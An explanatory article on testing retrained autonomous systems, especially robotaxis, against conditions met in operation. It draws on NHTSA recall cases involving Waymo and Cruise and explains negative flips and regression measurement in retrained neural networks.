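# Testing retrained autonomous systems on conditions met in operation

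## What retraining changes and how conditions met in use become tests

An autonomous system is a machine or program that performs tasks in an unstructured environment without human supervision. Song, Engström and Runeson (2021), in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, arrived at roughly this definition after reviewing 45 papers and questioning engineers from several industries. Examples include robotaxis, drones and mobile robots. Their makers usually change them after launch. An operator tests a version, deploys it, collects data from its use, retrains the software on those data and deploys the result.

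A release is a fixed version of the whole system, including its learned and hand-written parts. Retraining changes the system's learned parameters, the numbers that a training procedure sets from examples, usually using data collected since the last release. This can alter behaviour that passed earlier tests. Systems in use also keep meeting conditions that no test included, and driving more test miles is a poor way to address this. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers, and that a software change can require fresh evidence. The question is therefore what evidence justifies trusting a new release in conditions that the old tests lacked.

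Most of the public evidence comes from road vehicles, because robotaxi companies operate on public streets and must report safety defects to regulators. Researchers working with drones, aircraft and robots do much of the experimental work.

### From sensors to steering

Engineers commonly build driving software as a chain of four stages. Perception detects objects and road features in the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts that plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

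Machine learning entered this chain at the first stage, perception. In *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019) explain that it is very hard to define the correct output of camera-based perception from first principles, so labelled examples take the place of a specification. They found that prediction used learned, probabilistic and rule-based methods. Planning relied on search and optimization, and control relied on conventional feedback methods that engineers design by hand.

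The learned share of driving software has since grown. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used to rely on many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turns green. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large learned model that handles perception, predicts what will happen and generates the car's trajectories, and a separate onboard layer that checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Some other developers go further and train a single "end-to-end" network that maps sensor input directly to driving commands.

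A system's design affects what engineers can inspect after retraining. In a modular chain, they can compare the lists of objects that the old and new perception models pass to the planner. An end-to-end network may produce no such intermediate output. Even in a modular chain, close agreement between the old and new components does not guarantee that the whole systems will behave alike, because timing, correlated errors and feedback affect how the parts interact. Lambertenghi and colleagues make this point about simulators, but it also applies to retrained components.

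### Retraining and the alternatives to it

Suppose a power cut has put out the traffic signal at a city intersection, and a robotaxi drives through without slowing. Its operator can respond in several ways, which can be combined.

| Change | What the operator alters | Where driving can change | Response to the dark signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Learned parameters | Anywhere the system uses the retrained model | Train the model again with recordings of dark signals |
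| Code change | A hand-written rule | Wherever the rule applies, and in whatever depends on it | Add a rule: if the map shows a signal and no lamp is lit, stop |
| Map change | The stored description of the roads | Mainly at the edited places | Mark the intersection as out of order |
| Narrowing the permitted conditions | The limits on where and when the cars may drive | Routes and availability, but not driving skill | Suspend trips in districts without power |

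Retraining differs from other changes mainly in how far its effects can spread. An engineer can read an edited rule and trace which parts of the program use it, but nobody can do that with several million changed parameters. Conventional regression testing, which reruns old tests after a change, assumes that the effects of the change stay local. According to *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of testing for robots built on a common software framework, that assumption fails for autonomous systems generally. Even a code change can have distant effects, because a car that brakes earlier meets different traffic a moment later. Retraining can also spread effects through parameters shared across many situations.

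Operators often start with the quickest measure. After an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in April 2026, the company used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from roads at risk, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. After its cars entered freeway construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving and then updated the software in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists the improvements in behaviour, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether Waymo retrained a model, edited code or did both, so they cannot judge how widely to look for side effects.

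### The terms, applied to one intersection

An *operating condition* is a feature of the setting that can affect behaviour, such as the dark signal, dusk or a wet road. A *situation* is a combination of such conditions at one moment, for example a dark signal at dusk on a wet road, with a van waiting on the right and a pedestrian standing at the kerb. Much of the literature calls this a scene.

A *scenario* adds time to a scene. The robotaxi approaches at 30 mph, the van pulls out, and two seconds later the pedestrian steps off the kerb. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) uses a similar standard definition, in which a scenario starts from an initial scene and develops through further ones. A scenario used for testing must also be described precisely enough for someone to run it.

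A *new condition* is an operating condition, or a combination of them, that was absent from the tests of earlier releases. For example, those tests may have included dark traffic signals and wet roads, but never together. *Exposure* is how often a condition occurs in operation, per mile, hour or trip. Average exposure can mislead for dark signals, because a car may go months without meeting one, and then the whole fleet may meet dozens in an evening during a power cut.

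The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system's makers designed it to operate and its operator permits it to. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) lists road type, traffic, weather, lighting and geography as typical elements. The robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of one city, day and night, without snow. That description doesn't exclude dark signals, so the intersection is inside the ODD even if no test ever covered it.

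A *runtime monitor* is a component that watches a system in use and flags unusual inputs, doubtful outputs or broken safety rules. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by the threat they address, with runway detection from a landing aircraft as their test case. An ODD monitor checks whether conditions are within the permitted limits, and would raise no alarm at the dark signal. An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data, and might flag the image of an unlit signal. An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for inputs on which this particular model is likely to fail, even if they look ordinary. It might react when the detector's output flickers between "red" and "no signal".

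A *test oracle* is the rule for deciding whether a system's behaviour in a test was acceptable. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) proposes keeping the oracle separate from the scenario, so that a test case consists of a scenario plus one or more evaluation criteria. Where the law treats a dark signal as an all-way stop, the oracle might require the car to stop at the line, give way to the van and the pedestrian, and then move off within ten seconds of the way becoming clear. The time limit is needed because a car that stopped and never moved again would otherwise pass.

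A *regression* is a failure in a release where an earlier release behaved correctly. The retrained robotaxi would have a regression if it stopped properly at the dark signal but began stopping at green lights when the sun was low. Researchers call a single test case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong a *negative flip*.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Here it might claim that the new release handles failed signals in this city without unreasonable risk, and support the claim with test results and an argument for why those tests represent the city's streets. In 2021 Song and colleagues found no settled standard for what counts as a pass or for how to repeat tests after a revision. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to UN News' *New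 global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft of those rules required manufacturers to submit a safety case and to show that their test methods are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

### What each kind of test can reproduce

Replay feeds a recording from the road into the new release. It preserves the real dusk, reflections on the wet asphalt and sensor noise, so it is a good test of whether the new perception model detects the unlit signal. Replay works less well once the new release acts differently from the old one. If the old release drove through and the new one brakes, the recording continues from a position the car no longer occupies, and the van never responds to the braking. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares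 this to stepping into a video in which the surrounding traffic does not react to the car.

In closed-loop simulation, the system's actions change what happens next. Engineers can let the van react, make the rain heavier or move the pedestrian, and run thousands of variants without endangering anyone. They can also combine the two methods, as Waymo (2026) demonstrated with a simulation that begins by following a real event and continues with camera and lidar images from a generative model.

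A simulator may not match real streets. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish between false confidence, which comes from a simulator more benign than reality, and false alarms, which come from failures only the simulator produces. They also warn that a learned simulator's match with recorded data does not establish its accuracy once the car leaves the recorded path, as a retrained car often will. Evidence of accuracy tends to be narrow. Of the 235 studies they examined, only 61 reported more than one type of measurement among sensor realism, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. The developer Waabi reports a 99.7% "realism score" for its simulator from its own paired tests, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). That overall score does not show that the simulator is accurate for conditions the paired tests left out.

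Some test setups combine real and simulated parts. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the physical computer to simulated inputs, and vehicle-in-the-loop testing puts a physical car into partly or fully virtual surroundings. These setups include real timing or real brakes, but the traffic is simulated.

On a closed course, engineers can switch off a traffic signal, wet the road and send a dummy pedestrian across. The tyres, sensors and delays are real. But each run takes a crew and a track, so engineers can test only a small number of variations, and hired drivers who know the script may not behave like people driving home in a blackout.

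Road testing uses real conditions, so nothing has to be simulated, but testers can't arrange a power cut, and the failures they are looking for put other people at risk. Waymo maintains that nothing replaces miles driven without a human in the car, because human supervision or simulation can hide the difficulty of novel situations. Waymo has an interest in that view, having driven more such miles than almost anyone else. The view still has some merit, because a safety driver who takes the wheel at a dark traffic signal ends the scenario before anyone learns how it would have turned out.

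### The loop from operation to test

Put in order, the work runs as follows.

1. Monitor. Runtime monitors pick out the moments worth keeping from more driving than people could ever review (Waymo's fleet covers millions of miles a week). Without them, engineers hear about the dark signal from a complaint or a crash report, and do not hear about the near misses at all.

2. Record. The car saves its sensor data, its outputs and its software version from before and after the flag, so that engineers can reconstruct the event. If it saves only the flag, they know that something happened at the intersection but cannot rerun it.

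3. Describe. Engineers or labelling software express the event in terms that apply to other recordings as well, which lets them find similar events, estimate exposure, create variants and measure how much of the ODD their tests cover. Without a description, one recording remains one test, and a release can pass it while failing at the next intersection.

4. Split. Some of the collected events go into training, and others stay out of it as *held-out conditions*, to serve as independent tests. If the same power cut supplies both, a good result may show only that the model has memorised that evening.

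5. Retrain. Training on the new events together with older data aims to teach the system the new condition while preserving what it could already do. An operator who only narrows the ODD keeps the cars away from dark signals for a while and leaves the weakness in place.

6. Test the old and new releases on the same scenarios, both the newly collected ones and the earlier collection. With no results from the old release, engineers cannot tell a regression from a long-standing weakness, and with no earlier scenarios they will miss the car that now stops at green lights.

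7. Release in stages. A small number of cars, or a restricted area, limits how many people a remaining fault can reach. An update to the whole fleet at once puts the same fault into every car on the same evening.

8. Monitor again. Results from the street show whether the remedy works outside the tests and whether anything else has gone wrong. An operator that stops looking may mistake a passed test for a solved problem: in a US inquiry into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed its remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

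Waymo has publicly described much of this loop. A learned evaluator, the Critic, flags poor driving. The company generates better alternatives as training data and tests the retrained software in simulation, where the Critic verifies the fix. A safety review then decides on release. In its two posts on the subject, Waymo does not mention keeping some of the flagged events out of training, though it may well do so. Waymo also says that the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one foundation model. If that model represents unlit signals badly, the car may mishandle them, the simulator may render them wrongly and the Critic may miss the error. Waymo acknowledges a version of this problem when it writes that, without a robust Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Lambertenghi and colleagues give a stricter general rule that results do not count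 as independent evidence when the tests share modelling errors.

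## Case reports: robotaxis that failed in conditions their tests had missed

NHTSA's safety recall records are the fullest public record of releases that passed their makers' tests and then failed in service. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a standard form describing the defect, the remedy and the events that led to the recall. A robotaxi company that owns its whole fleet usually carries out the recall as a software update, without sending cars to a workshop. Waymo accounts for most of the recent cases, partly because its cars drive so many miles.

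The failures fall into three kinds. In the first, a new release changes how the cars behave in a condition they used to handle. In the second, a known condition arrives in a more severe form, or in more places at once, than the tests seem to have covered. In the third, an operator fixes a failure, but the fix does not cover other forms of the same condition. A case can belong to more than one kind, as the school bus case does.

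### The stopped school bus: new behaviour in a familiar condition

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a hinged sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. In Texas, where many of these events happened, drivers must stop for the signals and stay stopped.

Waymo's cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way when the software classed them as blocking what the company calls priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo issued a release that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, with the new method, the software classed some cars waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Those cars then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its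 stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this in earlier releases.

Each part could have looked sound on its own. Moving aside is sensible when a city bus is trying to pull out, and the new prediction method may have been more accurate on average. The failure came from how the two parts interacted, so a test of the predictor alone could have shown an improvement. Waymo does not disclose whether it retrained a model, replaced one or rewrote code, so the case is evidence of how a changed predictor can affect the rest of a system, however the change was made. Each time the new release passed a bus that the earlier one would have waited for counts as a negative flip.

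Many of the cars slowed down or stopped at first. A test that ended when the car stopped would have missed the fault. To catch it, the test bus would have had to stay stopped with its lights on for as long as a real bus takes to load. Waymo has not said which kind of test it ran.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, about four weeks after its date. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had gone back in. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the event, which brought no citation, but engineers only later recognised it as the first of its kind. In October they analysed a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with the stop arm out, which led them to the cause.

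By then a video had reached the regulator. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which describes an event in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus, halted, then drove around its front and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. Neither document links this event to the one in Waymo's chronology, and the details differ, since the Atlanta car stopped and the other only slowed. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and concluded that other such incidents had probably happened already.

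On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule. After validation that Waymo described as successful, it installed the new software in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event. The software no longer prioritised getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus, and it included other improvements to behaviour around school buses. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo told NHTSA that it had linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

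### School buses after the repair

The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had written to Waymo about 19 documented violations and asked the company to stop driving when pupils travel. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email sent to Waymo on 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether the company would comply and whether it had a fix (Topka, 2025). Waymo replied publicly in early December that it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

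On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote human assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the stop. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

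The November repair addressed what made a stopped car set off again, and on East Oltorf Street the car did wait. But a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, and the system's design let that answer override two extended stop arms. Simulating the driving software alone would not have found this fault. A test would also have to include remote assistants, along with the images they see, the delays involved and the mistakes they make.

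Two days later another Waymo car in Austin passed a bus on a special-needs route, according to the district's reports to the NTSB. By early 2026 the district had counted 24 alleged violations in the school year, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. KXAN, a local broadcaster, had by then reported on 22 of the videos, seven of which showed children. Waymo told the newspaper that its performance had materially improved since the update, and that it had met the district and worked with it on a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions".

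That exercise is the clearest example in these cases of an operator deliberately collecting variants of a condition. It also suggests that Waymo suspected some cars were misreading the signals. If so, the November change to the priority rule could not have fully fixed the problem, because it helped only once a car had recognised an active bus. Waymo did not say whether it held any of the recordings out of training for testing.

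On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that this one will also look for the causes of incidents that occurred after the remedy. NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to both Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) and St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

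The two statements can both be true, because the sources count different things.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations it tied to the August release | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Violations listed in its letter | School year to November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | Alleged violations | School year to early 2026 | 24 |
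| Atlanta public schools | Violations | Not given | 6 |
| NHTSA | Reported incidents | Up to the query of November 2026 | Total not public; most after 17 November 2025 |

Austin counted 19 violations by late November and five more over the following months, which suggests a slowdown. NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the repair probably rests on incidents in other cities or later in the year. (News reports in November 2026 still gave 19 for Austin.) The period after the repair was also much longer than the two months the faulty release was in wide use, so most incidents could fall after the repair even if the weekly rate had dropped. Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and schools close for much of the time between March and November. Still, if the repair had covered the condition, there would have been few later incidents.

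### Freeway construction: repairs that missed the variants

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered public rides on them in November 2025. The cars must have encountered construction zones in that time, but freeway closures take many forms, and Waymo's cars encountered several of them one after another.

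In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what it calls operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures. These might work for roadworks on a published schedule.

On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where construction was under way. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If a car does not recognise the zone, engineers need recordings of cones and signs to test its perception. If it recognises the zone and enters anyway, they need scenarios that combine a lane closure with a competing hazard, such as a vehicle drifting towards the car, and a test oracle that defines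 the right choice.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its 17 June filing with NHTSA described the remedy only in outline. According to an amended version of 2 July, cars would recognise construction zones better, rank them higher against other hazards and slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also improved the response to emergency vehicles in such zones and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one. The updates began on 16 June, freeway trips started to resume on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

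*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's filing for the November recall, 26E086, lists eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). This wording suggests the update was meant to keep cars away from closures more than to improve their driving near them. On 9 November, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

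Those three cars were on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which police drive abreast to slow or hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson calls the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and points out that the new incidents came after the corrective actions for the events of 18 May.

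Waymo must show the DMV that its cars detect and respond safely to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to California freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets, and said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It filed the recall on 19 November, when it had no permanent remedy ready.

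Press reports disagree about the size of that recall. Rivers, working from the recall documents, gives 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, and Wilkins gives over 4,400. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives 3,871, but that is the exact number in the June recall and was probably carried over, so 4,488 is the better figure. There were eleven events in total (eight plus three), but the three on 9 November were cars entering a single closure, and seven cars had entered lanes on one day in May. Cars with the same software tend to repeat a mistake at the same place, so the eleven entries represent fewer than eleven different situations.

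The most obvious explanation for the autumn events is that the June repair covered some forms of closure and missed others. But Waymo kept issuing software after June, so the events may instead be regressions, caused by a later release that broke a working repair. A third possibility is that some of the cars never had the June remedy in the form that Waymo described, because the June recall covered only the fifth-generation system and the November one covers the sixth generation too. The first explanation calls for collecting more kinds of closure, the second for rerunning the June tests on every later release, and the third for repeating them on each generation of the system. Waymo could tell the explanations apart by running the June and October releases on recordings of the eight events.

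### Known conditions at a new severity or scale

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down and drove in. Waymo told NHTSA that on higher-speed roads its cars might slow but not stop for such water, and recalled 3,791 vehicles. Slowing is the right response to a large puddle, so the car's behaviour would have passed wet-road tests that used shallow water. The missing tests were those with water deep enough that the car should stop. A record that described this event only as "standing water, car slowed" would have made it look like a success.

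During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections across the affected districts, as videos on social media showed. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm its choice. So many signals were out at once that the requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo had adopted the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

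To reproduce that failure, a simulation needs hundreds of cars sharing a limited number of assistants. One car at one dark signal is not enough, however accurately the unlit lamps are rendered. In the terms used earlier, this was a new exposure to an old operating condition. Engineers could have estimated the load without a driving simulation, using figures an operator has: the number of cars, how often each meets a dark signal, the share of those encounters that prompt a request and the time an assistant takes to reply. As an invented example, suppose that 300 cars each meet a dark signal every five minutes and one encounter in ten prompts a request. That makes six requests a minute, so if each reply takes a minute, fewer than six assistants would fall behind.

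On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Cruise traced the crash to its prediction software. The car had detected both halves of the bus as it pulled out, but the rear half then blocked its view of the front half. The software kept predicting the motion of the whole bus from the hidden front half, so the car braked too late when the rear half slowed. Cruise updated its fleet within two days and filed recall 23E-029, covering 300 vehicles, the following month. Its cars encountered buses and partly hidden vehicles every day, but the new condition was an articulated bus with its front half completely hidden.

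The other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 also involved a person hidden from view. It concerned intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, one of its cars had been following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November. In both crashes, the software had to determine how long to rely on something it had detected a moment earlier. A test made from a single camera image cannot reproduce that problem, because it depends on the sequence of events.

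### What case reports cannot show

The filings in these cases don't give the number of times the cars met the condition and behaved correctly. Waymo's 12 school bus citations fell within about seven weeks, in which the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles at NHTSA's estimate of two million a week, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. That rate is nearly useless because most of those miles involved no stopped school bus. A useful rate would be violations per stopped bus encountered, calculated separately for the release before August, the August release and the repaired one. Waymo's Safety Board had information about how often human drivers pass school buses, but the filing includes neither that rate nor Waymo's.

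Comparisons between operators are also misleading without figures for how often each fleet encounters such conditions. Waymo's fleet appears in almost every case here because it is large and drives every day. A smaller operator with a worse system might have no recalls because its cars rarely encounter a flooded road or a lane closed overnight.

Which failures become known also depends on chance and outside attention. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation because of a media report. In Austin, cameras on the school buses' stop arms recorded the violations, and a city without them would have recorded fewer from the same driving. The January event stands out because the NTSB published the exchange with the remote assistant. Other wrong answers from assistants may have gone unnoticed. Near misses and odd behaviour that harmed nobody mostly stay in the operators' logs, though a test engineer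 might learn as much from them.

The companies provide the explanations of cause. They have the data and engineers to find out what went wrong, and they face legal consequences for misleading a regulator, but they choose how much to explain. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left empty in the school bus, flood and freeway filings. It gave its explanations under the description of the defect instead, at very different lengths. In the school bus filing, Waymo described a mechanism that engineers could check for in other systems. In the freeway filing, it gave two possible causes joined by "and/or", and in the flood filing it described what the car did without explaining why. An outside investigation can add to these accounts, as the NTSB's did for the event of 12 January. The NTSB's findings on the Austin incidents are not final.

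The largest gap in the public record concerns the tests themselves. We can only infer that they missed these conditions, from the fact that the makers released the cars. Waymo's filing does not list the scenarios that the August 2025 release had to pass, and it describes the testing of the repair only as "successful validation". Several explanations would fit this record. Waymo may have had no scenario in which a bus stayed stopped for a full minute. It may have had one, but with an oracle that stopped checking too soon. The simulated bus may have behaved in a way that never triggered the rule about priority vehicles. Or a test may have revealed the problem, and someone may have judged it rare enough to accept. Preventing the next case requires knowing which of these happened, because adding more collected scenarios would fix only the first problem.

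## Theory: why retraining can spoil behaviour that was already right

Retraining on recordings of a missed scenario can fix the known failure but also change how the system behaves in scenarios it already handled well.

### Why the effects of training spread

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of parameters. It uses many of the same parameters for every input. When training adjusts parameters to correct one case, such as dark traffic signals, it also changes the output in other cases that depend on them.

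A toy model with two parameters shows the effect. Suppose a car stops at a signal whenever this score exceeds 0.5:

score = w₁ × (how unlit the lamp looks) + w₂ × (how green it looks)

At first w₁ is 0.4 and w₂ is −0.6, and the car drives through dark signals. Training on dark signals alone raises w₁ to 1.0. It leaves w₂ unchanged, because a dark signal has no green in it.

| Signal | Looks unlit | Looks green | Score before | Score after |
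|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.40: drives through (wrong) | 1.00: stops (right) |
| Green, ordinary daylight | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.50: drives on (right) | −0.44: drives on (right) |
| Green, low sun on the lamp | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.10: drives on (right) | 0.52: stops (wrong) |

The retrained car passes tests with a dark signal and an ordinary green one. It fails only at a washed-out green lamp, where nobody was trying to change its behaviour.

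In a real network, the effect of one small training step on an old case is roughly

change in output on the old case ≈ −η × ℓ′ × (g_old · g_new)

Here η is the step size and ℓ′ is how fast the error on the new case changes with the output. Each g is a gradient, a list of how strongly each parameter affects the output on that case. The last term is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. It is zero only if the cases rely on different parameters or the effects cancel. Engineers can calculate this term for a case they have stored, but the formula holds for only one small step, and retraining takes thousands of steps.

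For ordinary software, engineers can use change-impact analysis to choose which tests to run after an edit. A tool records which functions each test runs, then selects the tests that reach the edited function, directly or through other functions, and skips the rest. In a retrained network, every test runs through the changed parameters, so tracing gives no reason to skip any of them. Research on choosing tests still focuses mostly on ordinary programs, which account for 88 of the 122 studies in *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems*.

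### Counting what an average hides

Average accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of damage. If an old model gets 9,500 of 10,000 test cases right and a new one gets 9,600 right, the new model may still fail on as many as 400 cases that the old one got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,350 | 150 |
| Old model wrong | 250 | 250 |

Accuracy on the 10,000 cases rises from 95% to 96%, yet 150 cases that used to work now fail. The *negative flip rate* is the share of all cases that go from right to wrong, here 150 / 10,000 = 1.5%. These 150 cases make up more than a third of the new model's 400 errors. The two accuracy figures alone are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 400.

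Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined this measure for image classifiers. They compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting parameters. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each network was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would make about 5.2% of cases go from right to wrong without changing overall accuracy. So retraining causes some flips whatever the new data contain.

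The proposed remedy, focal distillation, adds a penalty during training when the new model's output departs from the old one's. The penalty has a basic weight α for every training example, plus an extra weight β for examples the old model got right, so it pushes the new model less strongly to copy the old one's mistakes. In a test that retrained a network of the same design, focal distillation cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Simply giving more weight to examples the old model got right lowered the negative flip rate only to 5.72% on that dataset, and raised it from 7.77% to 11.07% on another.

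In *DriveAnchor*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a driving planner at the Chinese company Meituan to avoid static obstacles and road edges. They tested it on 21,082 closed-loop cases before and after fine-tuning, and the number of passes rose from 9,441 to 9,656. This net gain of 215 came from 969 cases that went from failure to success and 754 that went from success to failure. Those 754 cases were 3.6% of the total, which is the negative flip rate, and 8% of the cases that the old planner had passed. Passes rose most in cases that involved edging around an obstacle, which is close to what the training rewarded, and fell by 30 in a mixed category of other manoeuvres.

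Some of those 754 flips may be noise, because a simulator does not always give the same result for the same scenario. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one scenario five times with the same traffic seed in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. Running the old release twice shows how many cases flip when nothing has changed, and only flips beyond that number are evidence against the new release.

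### Which cases flip, and what reduces the number

Knowing in advance which cases are at risk would help testers, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that the old model's low confidence does not fully explain negative flips. Across six updates of language models, the best warning sign depended on the type of task. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) gives one reason why confident answers flip in image classifiers. Adding new categories shrinks the lead that the right answer has over its rivals, so a slight shift can overturn it. A perception model that learns a new type of roadside object could have the same problem.

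*MUSCLE* (2024) found that language-model updates with smaller performance gains had more negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If driving models behave the same way as language models, a mature system that improves a little with each release needs case-by-case comparison as much as a new one does.

Researchers have since tried remedies other than focal distillation. Running several models and combining their answers reduces flips, but it multiplies the computing a car must do. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that averaging the parameters of several new models into one worked as well, without the extra computing. Some methods cap the flip rate during training, and others keep the old model in service alongside the new one and choose between their answers for each input, according to *Multimodal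 Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026).

Repairing more faults tends to cause more new ones. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 repair methods on five image datasets. Methods that adjusted only selected layers had an average negative flip rate of 0.94%, against 1.94% for those that retrained or fine-tuned the whole model. One retraining method fixed 36.49% of the old model's failures but introduced new faults on 12.39% of all test images. If the old model got about 6,550 of 10,000 test images right, as in one of the datasets, that would mean roughly 1,260 repairs and 1,240 new faults. A very cautious method caused no new faults but repaired almost nothing. Only 11 of the 63 combinations of method and dataset fixed more than 5% of faults without lowering accuracy.

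### Forgetting, and replay of old data

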